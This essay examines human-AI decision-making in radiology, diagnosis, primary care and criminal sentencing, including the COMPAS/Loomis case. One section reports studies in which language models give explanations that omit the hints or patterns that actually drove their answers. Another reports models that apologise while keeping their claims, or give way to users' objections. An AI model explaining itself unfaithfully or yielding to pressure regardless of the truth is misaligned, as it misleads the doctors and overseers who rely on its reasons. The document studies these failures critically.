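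The evidence for this account is good but indirect. Nobody observed what the radiologists were thinking, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. The analysis also assumes that the probabilities a radiologist reported without the AI capture everything in her reading that overlaps with the AI's. Even if the equation is right, it describes what the radiologists did without explaining why. They may have reasoned badly, or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the AI works. Outright distrust seems unlikely to be the main cause, since only 16% said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate.

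### Giving each case to the AI or to a radiologist

If radiologists cannot be relied on to combine the AI's prediction with their own judgement, a hospital could use the prediction to assign each X-ray to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues compared these three options for each level of the AI's prediction.

Having radiologists use the AI was rarely better than relying on one or the other alone. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, seeing its prediction improved radiologists' estimates, but the AI alone did even better. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. Readings also took about 4% longer with the AI.

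The share of cases that should go to radiologists depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. The researchers assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. On those assumptions, the AI should decide almost every airspace opacity case if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, the share that should go to a radiologist grows to 51%, and in most of those cases the radiologist should work without the AI.

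This conclusion depends on how the radiologists in the experiment behaved. If they followed the correct rule, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI, because she would lose nothing by seeing its prediction. The calculation also considers one abnormality at a time, but a hospital saves little by letting the AI rule out fluid in the lungs if a radiologist must still check the same X-ray for a broken rib. Nobody tried the policy in a clinic. The Spanish mammography trial came close, but its radiologists had the AI's help with the scans it had not cleared.

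### Testing whether people add information

Contextual information is still a reason to keep a radiologist involved. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a white patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, while its absence makes cancer more likely, but the AI has no information about whether the patient has a cough.

A doctor can have information the AI lacks and still be less accurate overall, so comparing their accuracy does not show whether she has it. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for such information and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard formula based on nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure, estimates a patient's need for hospital care. The doctors admitted 99% of the patients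 who turned out to need hospital care but sent home only 24% of those who did not. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have admitted 98% of the first group and sent home 33% of the second.

The test uses pairs of patients who are identical on all nine facts. The formula must treat them alike, so doctors can tell them apart only by using other information. In 44 of 1,000 such pairs, the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed care. The doctors admitted the patient who needed care in 42 of these pairs and the wrong patient in 2. Guessing would have been right in about 22.

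The doctors therefore knew something that no formula using only those nine facts could capture. For example, they may have asked about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and aren't included in the score. A weakness of the study is that admission can affect the outcome, because a patient in hospital is more likely to receive the urgent treatment that counted as proof of need. This problem is smaller because a different specialist usually decided on that treatment, and because the researchers also counted patients who were sent home and came back.

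No two X-rays are identical, so the test needs another way to find matching patients. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, sort patients into groups within which no model of a chosen type can predict the outcome much better than by giving everyone the same probability. They then check whether the human's judgement still predicts the outcome inside each group. If it does, they prove that a simple formula based on that judgement reduces the squared error of any such model by at least

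4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)²

apart from a small approximation error. Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the human's judgement, and Cov is their covariance within the group, a measure of how far they rise and fall together.

Suppose no model can distinguish between 100 patients, 40 of whom have a collapsed lung. The best estimate a model can give is 40% for each patient. A radiologist calls 50 of them positive, and 30 of those have the condition, compared with 10 of the 50 she calls negative. The covariance between her calls and the condition is 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.10, so the formula gives an improvement of 0.04. Assigning 60% to the patients she called positive and 20% to the others reduces the average squared error by that amount, from 0.24 to 0.20. Her calls improve the estimates, even though she is right about only 70 of the 100 patients, because they help distinguish patients whom the models could not.

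On chest X-rays, people did not outperform the algorithms on average, but their judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. These patients can be identified in advance, which would help a hospital decide whose X-rays a radiologist should read.

These results suggest an arrangement that is not among Agarwal and colleagues' three options. The radiologist could give her opinion without seeing the AI's, and a formula could combine the two. The formula would allow for the overlap because its weights come from cases where both opinions and the outcome are known. The combination with an AUC of 0.88 worked this way. However, a radiologist who knows that a formula will adjust her estimate might exaggerate it, a possibility Agarwal and colleagues leave to future research.

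### Combinations of people and AI in other tasks

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments on many kinds of task. They measured differences in standard deviations so that results on different scales could be compared. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, as one would expect if people give too little weight to an AI that outperforms them.

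Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using 420 papers. People performed 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks.

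Comparing a human-AI combination with the better of the two working alone is a demanding test, because it assumes the hospital or bank knows in advance which will be better. In small experiments, chance also affects which one looks better. Results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular use. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments differed in other ways too, so dividing the work may not be the cause.

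### Sending uncertain cases to people

In an approach computer scientists call "learning to defer", a model decides the cases it can handle and passes the rest to a person. Hospitals planning to use it usually assume that their radiologists will be as accurate on those they receive as they were on a normal mix of cases.

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods for choosing which cases an AI defers to a person. It used chest X-rays labelled for a collapsed lung, where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. When set to defer about 10% of all cases, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. A person who receives only deferred cases therefore sees a much higher proportion of the rarer class than the hospital does.

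In a separate experiment, 226 people sorted 150 images of galaxies into two types. Those whose set contained more of one type made more mistakes on that type. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mixture and began to doubt their correct answers after giving the same one many times in a row, as students do in multiple-choice exams. Radiologists are used to long runs of normal scans and might not react this way, but a hospital would have to measure their accuracy on deferred cases before relying on it.

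*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) questions the idea that unaided people are better at the cases a model finds uncertain. It considers consumer credit and reoffending, where the outcome has not happened yet. A chest X-ray shows a lung that is already either diseased or healthy, and a radiologist may see what the AI missed. When a credit model gives an applicant a 50% chance of default, the loan officer can't observe the outcome either. The uncertainty may come from a thin file, which she could add to, or from events that nobody can foresee, such as the applicant losing his job.

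On legal grounds, Sargeant and colleagues would rather show an uncertain prediction with a warning than withhold it. They leave open whether this leads to better decisions. A warning might not be enough, because middling predictions made the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment less accurate even though they could see from the probability that the AI was unsure. But withholding the prediction could be a mistake in lending. Deferring difficult cases would leave people to decide the complex loans, on which the car lender's equation had its largest advantage.

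## Language models as second opinions in diagnosis

The AI in the chest X-ray experiment returned a probability for each abnormality on a fixed list. A language model can read the notes on almost any patient, propose diagnoses that nobody listed in advance, write out reasons for them, and reply if the doctor objects. A doctor can therefore use it much as she would a colleague, for a second opinion on the whole case.

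### Emergency patients in Boston

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared second opinions from doctors and from OpenAI's o1 model on 76 randomly selected patients at a Boston emergency department. They took each patient's record as it stood at three points: at triage, when staff decide how urgent a new case is; after an emergency doctor had seen the patient; and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1 and two experienced hospital doctors wrote lists of up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them. The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it:

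| | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Graders who recognise a machine's style might favour it or mark it down, so the researchers asked them to guess the source of each list. One grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. When the first grader did guess, the guess was nearly always right, so the blinding was good but not perfect. The two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time. This matters most at admission, where o1 was ahead of the first doctor by just two patients.

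Both o1 and the doctors did better as the record grew, and o1's lead was no longer statistically significant at admission. By then the record contains test results and the emergency doctor's findings, which probably make many diagnoses clear. At triage there is little information, so it helps to think of many conditions that could explain a few symptoms. A model can also pick out a detail that busy people miss. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved at first and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working, but the model correctly pointed to the patient's history of lupus, which can inflame the heart.

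At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients and the first doctor about 42. As with the loan officer and the credit model, these totals don't show how often the two disagreed. A hospital that always followed o1 would have lost no correct diagnoses if o1 was right about every patient the doctor was right about. But the totals would be the same if o1 alone was right about 34 patients and the doctor alone about 25, and the hospital would then have lost 25 correct diagnoses. Wei Xing, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, objected that the study does not analyse where the model fails, such as whether its errors are concentrated among elderly patients or those with unusual symptoms.

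The two doctors in the comparison worked from the same text as o1, so they too lacked what the treating doctor could see and hear. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang (2026) that he looks at his patients and hears the hesitation in their voices, and that the models are good at using information a doctor has already gathered. The record o1 read depended partly on human judgement, because somebody had chosen what to ask the patient and what to write down. Rodman doubts that o1 would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

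An accurate list of diagnoses is also only part of emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors often have to decide where to send a patient and what to treat first, rather than find the exact diagnosis. In another of their experiments, an early version of o1 was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss.

o1 dates from 2024, and the first version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), came out that December. Thomas Buckley, who helped lead the research, called the model "ancient history", according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients in a New Study*. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well, but better diagnoses help patients only if doctors recognise them as better.

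### Doctors who could consult a model

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran an early test of this, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They recruited 50 American doctors and gave a random half access to GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis, and sensible next steps.

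The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. Doctors with access to GPT-4 would have scored higher by copying its answers, provided they had written prompts as good as the researchers'.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists several proposed explanations. The doctors may have written poor prompts, held on to their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial tested none of these. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, because it gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis and the doctors had only about nine minutes per case. GPT-4's 92% score comes from three runs on the same six cases, so its lead over doctors working without it could be anywhere from 2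 to 30 points.

In a later trial, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) report a benefit for students as well.

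Brodeur and colleagues compared median scores on the management cases, which were 41% for doctors with GPT-4, 42% for GPT-4 alone and 34% for doctors without it. Xing suggested that the doctors using GPT-4 may have unconsciously deferred to it. But similar medians don't show that they gave the same answers as the model, and in the diagnostic trial doctors using GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. The early version of o1 scored 89% on the management cases, so a doctor who had learned from experience how far to trust GPT-4 would soon have trusted its successor too little.

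### Deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias occurs when people follow a system's output despite having enough evidence to reject it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this bias in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

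These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who saw the original advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the wrong advice lowered scores only in the three cases where it appeared, it lowered them by about 28 points in each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger.

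The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. Doctors who accepted an error were not necessarily biased. People have reason to believe a source they know is usually right, and these doctors had no reason to expect that half of the advice would be wrong. They were at fault only where the case notes contained enough information to reveal the error.

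The American doctors seem to have underused good advice, while the Pakistani doctors seem to have relied too much on bad advice. A single doctor can make both mistakes. Suppose she and a model disagree about 100 patients, and the model is right about 80 of them and she is right about the other 20. If she accepts half of the model's suggestions but can't tell the good ones from the bad, she rejects 40 correct suggestions and accepts 10 wrong ones, so she ends up right about 50 patients. If training persuades her to accept three-quarters of the suggestions, and she still can't tell which are good, she is right about 65 patients but accepts 15 wrong suggestions. To reduce both kinds of error, she needs some sign of which suggestions are wrong.

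A more recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such a sign. It gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, and a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

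The ratings were averages from three other language models, so these doctors had three further opinions as well as a warning. Those opinions may be less useful in practice. The researchers had written the errors themselves, and other models could detect them because they had no tendency to make the same mistakes. When a model makes an error of its own, others trained on similar text may make the same error and rate it favourably.

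### Alerts in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, automatically sends a clinician's notes to GPT-4o whenever she finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice she can choose to read. A red alert opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged. Clinicians had to press a button to run an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

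In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among those who had it. Some of the researchers work for OpenAI, which also paid for the study.

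At first, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as colleagues who weren't shown its alerts. The rate fell substantially after Penda coached its staff and showed each of them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with others'. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found most of them sound, so this was probably an improvement. But the rate measures agreement with GPT-4o, and pressure to lower it also makes clinicians more likely to give in to a mistaken alert.

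*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reports a later randomised trial, which assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the other.

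Reviewers again gave higher ratings to the notes of clinicians who had the tool, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. Patients did not clearly benefit, perhaps because failures were rare, which made a modest effect hard to detect. The notes may also have improved more than the care did, because the tool comments on the same notes that the reviewers read.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 red alerts, which mark conflicts between the clinician and the model. The experts rated 918 of them as at least mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 of the alerts fully and 573 partly, and did not follow the other 232. Even if those 232 included all 82 alerts rated neutral or worse, the remaining 150 gave advice that the experts thought mostly sound. Some clinicians may have had good reasons that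 were missing from the notes, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians rejected only 232 alerts outright, so at least 484 of the 716 responses that the experts criticised came from clinicians who had followed the model's advice fully or in part.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

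A red alert comes with a rationale, and a chatbot can explain its diagnosis at any length, but the stated reasons may not be the ones that led to the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, but their explanations cited the content of the question without mentioning the pattern.

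Newer models write out a long chain of working before they answer, but this working can leave out what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its working 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Length was not a sign of honesty, since working that left out the hint was on average longer than working that mentioned it.

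In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school. Its explanation matched the way people write about addition rather than the calculation it had performed.

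The same researchers gave the model a case with signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model represented pre-eclampsia internally before naming any diagnosis, and when the researchers suppressed that representation, it suggested a different symptom. So a model's answer can depend on the medical consideration that a doctor would expect, but the doctor cannot tell from the text whether it did.

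The hint experiment matters in hospitals because medical notes often contain hints. If a doctor types "probably pneumonia" and then asks for a diagnosis, the model may answer pneumonia because she suggested it, and cite the cough and fever as evidence. She would think she had a second opinion, but it would largely repeat her own. This overlap is harder to account for than the overlap between a radiologist and an image reader, because it depends on how she worded her notes. She can avoid it by leaving out her diagnosis, but AI Consult has to read the clinician's diagnosis to check it.

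### Contradicting the model

A language model's reaction to being questioned is harder to interpret than a colleague's. A colleague usually has a reason for changing her mind or standing by her view. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who had contradicted them without offering new facts, with objections such as "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15%, and replaced it with another in about 2%.

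The tone of a reply did not reliably show whether the model had kept its claim. In 85% of replies, the model praised the user, apologised or expressed agreement, but most replies with an explicit apology still kept the original claim. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of cases, compared with 40% for a small DeepSeek model. When the user had asked for health advice, 57% of replies referred the question to someone else, often a doctor, which is of little help if the user is a doctor.

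The conversations were artificial, another language model classified the replies, and the study was not designed to measure whether the models were more likely to drop claims that were wrong. A doctor needs to know this to interpret a model's response when she objects. If a model is right in 80% of its conflicts with her, the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. If it then drops 15% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones when she objects, the odds that its original answer was right stay at 4 to 1, whether it drops that answer or keeps it.

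Suppose instead that the model, when challenged, drops 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If it gives way, the chance that its original answer was correct falls from 80% to 57%, so that answer is still more likely right than wrong. If it stands firm, the chance rises only to 84%. A doctor who assumes she was right whenever the model gives way will therefore often have talked it out of the correct diagnosis. She learns more by giving it a fact, for example that the patient had her appendix removed years ago, and checking whether the revised diagnosis fits that fact better.

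### Reasons a doctor can check

A model's stated reason can be useful even if it played no part in producing the answer. If a model suggests kidney failure and cites a high potassium level, the doctor can look up the level, which bears on the diagnosis however the model reached its answer. But fluent reasons are almost no evidence that an answer is right if wrong answers come with equally fluent ones. Aldo Faisal, a professor of AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, warned that wrong answers become more dangerous as they become more fluent.

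Suppose again the model is right in 80% of its conflicts with the doctor, and she finds its reasons convincing in 90% of the cases where it is right and 75% of those where it is wrong. Being convinced should raise her confidence in the model's answer only from 80% to 83%. Now suppose she checks the main finding it cites, and the finding holds up in 90% of the cases where the model is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. If it holds up, the chance that the model is right rises to 92%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 36%, and she should go back to her own diagnosis or look for a third.

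A busy doctor may not have time to check a model's answer, and checking the statements in it will not reveal what it leaves out. A model can cite only true findings and omit the one that counts against its diagnosis. The doctor will notice the omission only if she examines the patient and reads the record herself. If she does this before she sees the model's answer, the answer cannot influence what she looks for.

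Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinician called Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her catch a problem she would otherwise have missed. The tool takes only typed notes as input, so it could not have detected the sound itself. At most it could have prompted her to listen more carefully, and the sound was then evidence she could judge for herself.

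## The Loomis sentence: group statistics and the individual defendant

A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can examine the patient again, but a judge can't check a prediction of future crime this way because the crime has not happened. The best-known court case about such a prediction began in La Crosse, Wisconsin, in February 2013, when someone fired two rounds from a sawn-off shotgun at a house. According to Chesterman's *Through A Glass, Darkly* (2020), police soon found Eric Loomis's car two miles away and caught him after a short chase.

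Prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences in connection with a shooting, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The plea agreement allowed the judge to consider the other charges in sentencing. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis faced at most 17 and a half years, and he received six in prison and five under supervision. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and a risk assessment from COMPAS, a court tool whose maker keeps its formula secret.

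### What COMPAS takes in and puts out

COMPAS draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* counts 137 questions, such as whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. Many of the answers help officials plan treatment and support, but the risk scores are based mainly on criminal history and make limited use of facts that can change, such as drug use. The report on Loomis listed 21 questions and answers behind his scores, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole.

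The program gives three risk scores from 1 to 10, for misconduct before trial, any new offence and violence. It labels scores of 8 to 10 "high", and Loomis scored high on all three. The scores are deciles, which rank the defendant against a comparison group. A score of 8 means roughly 70% of that group ranked lower, not that the defendant has an 80% chance of committing another crime.

The judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and that its score had only reinforced his own assessment. But the score came largely from Loomis's record, which he had already considered. The agreement between the score and his assessment is therefore weak confirmation, as when a radiologist and an AI both flag the same old scar as suspicious.

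### What the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed

Loomis appealed, arguing that using the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He said that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that he was entitled to a sentence based on him and not on a group, and that COMPAS wrongly took his sex into account.

In response to the complaint about secrecy, the Wisconsin Supreme Court said that Loomis could check the 21 answers and argue that other facts made the scores wrong. This would have let him correct a miscounted arrest, but not find out whether the formula gave arrests too much weight. The judges also accepted that men reoffend more often than women, and that a tool that ignored this difference would misjudge both. Loomis believed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it compared each person with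 others of the same sex.

The judges took the complaint about group data more seriously. They said that a sentence determined by the score would raise a constitutional problem, but that a judge who weighs the score with everything else has more information. Courts may therefore consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must carry warnings, including that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, and that nobody had yet tested the tool on a Wisconsin population.

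Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that courts may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson, also writing separately, complained that the court did not understand COMPAS and had refused a brief in which the tool's maker, Northpointe, offered to explain it.

It is hard for a judge to consider a score without relying on it. Suppose a judge grants probation whenever she thinks the risk of a new offence is below 50%, and without the score she estimates it at 48%. If she gives the score any weight, a high one can push her estimate above 50% and decide the case. But if she must have sufficient reasons without the score, it can never change that decision. It can still affect choices that the ruling leaves open, such as how often someone on probation must report or take a drug test.

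The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling stood. That year a Kansas appeals court ruled for a defendant named Walls, who had seen only a summary of his risk assessment. The two rulings are consistent, since Loomis had seen his answers. Even so, *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) argues that courts are wrong to treat a human's final say as a sufficient safeguard. Without the reasons for a score, a judge cannot tell how much weight to give it. For example, a judge who thought fatherhood lowered Loomis's risk could not know whether the score already took his infant son into account.

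### Untrained people and a formula with two facts

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) tested how much COMPAS adds to what anyone could predict from a defendant's file by comparing it with people recruited online. Each of the 400 participants read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, giving each defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years.

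*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) puts the participants' average accuracy at 62%. Pooling the participants' answers raised accuracy to 67%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). A formula that used only a defendant's age and number of earlier convictions also reached 67%, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). None of these figures is impressive, since about 48% of the defendants were arrested again and predicting "no rearrest" for everyone would have been right 52% of the time.

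The pooled participants and COMPAS agreed on 692 of 1,000 defendants. The formula introduced with the car loans, which links overall accuracy to disagreements, shows that COMPAS was right in 145 of the other 308 cases and the participants in 163, so their disagreement gave almost no indication of which to believe. When they agreed, they were right 73% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on only 55% of the defendants, so they were often wrong about the same people.

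Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, object that the experiment made the task unusually easy for people. The descriptions contained almost only facts known to predict reoffending, and participants learned after every answer whether it was right. Judges read long files full of irrelevant material and rarely find out what a defendant did next. Dressel and Farid had also noted that including changeable facts, such as drug use, had not made COMPAS more accurate. Holsinger and colleagues reply that relatively few of those facts affect its risk score, so its results cannot show whether such facts improve predictions.

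Lin and colleagues tested the complaint that the original experiment's conditions were too easy. When they repeated the experiment, people were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They then asked participants to predict arrests for violence, which were rarer, with only 11% of the defendants later arrested. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, no better than predicting "no" for everyone. People who received feedback were right 83% of the time, and people who did not, 60%. Participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers told them how rare these arrests were.

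Lin and colleagues also tested how well people and formulas ranked defendants by risk. Using data from a southwestern state, they gave participants ten additional facts about defendants, such as their work and drug use, but no feedback. The half of the defendants whom participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely more than the 50% expected from a random half. The figure was 74% for an established questionnaire called the LSI-R and 80% for a model the researchers fitted.

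Neither experiment involved judges, and no participant heard a defendant speak, but the results are still relevant to the Loomis case. A judge who knew Loomis's age and record could have made a prediction about as good as COMPAS's using a formula short enough to print in the judgment. A prediction based on her own impression of the whole file might well have been less accurate than either.

### The gatecrasher

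Better accuracy would not have answered Loomis's complaint that the score described other people. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed man who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent. Philosophers discuss this complaint as a problem about statistical evidence, which is evidence about an individual that consists only of frequencies in a group they belong to.

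L. Jonathan Cohen gave the standard example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. There were no tickets, and nobody saw who climbed the fence. The organiser sues one spectator. A civil court normally asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not, and the probability that this man did not pay is 50.1%. Yet most people think the spectator should win. Otherwise, the organiser could bring the same case against all 1,000 spectators and collect from every one of them, including the 499 who paid.

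Many people would still object to a verdict against the man if 990 of the 1,000 had climbed the fence, which would raise the probability to 99%. If instead 501 had climbed it, and a witness who is right 90% of the time said she saw him do so, the probability would be only about 90%. Yet her testimony seems a proper basis for a verdict, so it must supply something other than a high probability.

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, argues that individualized evidence is causally connected to the fact it is used to prove. A witness who saw a man climb the fence says so because he climbed it, but the attendance figures have no such connection to what he did. A defendant's future crimes cannot cause anything in his present file. But Thomson's account also allows for evidence of a cause, so an addiction that drives a man to steal would qualify. By this standard,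 a risk score is better evidence when the facts behind it help to cause crime than when they are only correlated with it. The statistics alone seldom show which is true. For example, a parent's time in jail might have harmed the child, or both might have lived in a heavily policed neighbourhood.

In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher ask whether the evidence would have been different if the claim were false. If the man had paid, the witness probably would not have described him on the fence, but the attendance figures would have been practically the same. Only the witness's evidence is therefore sensitive to the truth. Enoch and his co-authors think this matters to the law because of incentives. If courts hold spectators liable based on attendance figures, a spectator gains nothing by paying.

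COMPAS does badly on sensitivity. If Loomis had resolved after his arrest never to offend again, and had kept to it, his past arrests and most of his score would have been the same. It does better on incentives, because people can keep their scores down by staying out of trouble, though they cannot choose their age or their parents. *Supervising Automated Decisions* makes a similar objection to a medical questionnaire that counts a family history of drug abuse against patients who need painkillers. The chapter argues that people should, where possible, have a chance to avoid a burden by choosing well.

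Sarah Moss (2018) argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* that a verdict requires knowledge. A court with only the attendance figures does not know that the man climbed the fence, because it has not ruled out that he is one of the 499 who paid. Moss's theory suits sentencing better than the others because it allows for knowledge of probabilities as well as plain facts. A judge cannot know that a defendant will reoffend, but may know that he probably will. Moss thinks a group frequency is often not enough even for that. The judge has to keep in mind that the defendant may be an exception, and can dismiss that possibility only after looking at his own circumstances.

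### Whether a judge does anything different

Even a judge who looks at a defendant's own circumstances is comparing him with other people, as an insurer does when it records how a customer drives. Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that evidence that seems to concern only one person also depends on generalisations. A court believes a witness partly because people with good eyesight and no reason to lie are usually right.

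People who meet the individual may rely even more on group facts than a formula does. *Supervising Automated Decisions* describes a 1943 study by Sarbin in which counsellors interviewed new college students and predicted their grades. Two numbers, the student's rank at school and aptitude test result, accounted for 31% of the variation in grades but 49% of the variation in the counsellors' predictions. A formula using only those two numbers predicted grades slightly better than the counsellors did.

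Schauer's reply shows that the problem with the score cannot be that it generalises. The witness's testimony still differs from the attendance figures, because it depends on what this man did. A judge who predicts a crime has no such advantage over a formula. She may know more about the defendant's plans and attitudes, but her evidence, like the formula's, comes from before the predicted crime.

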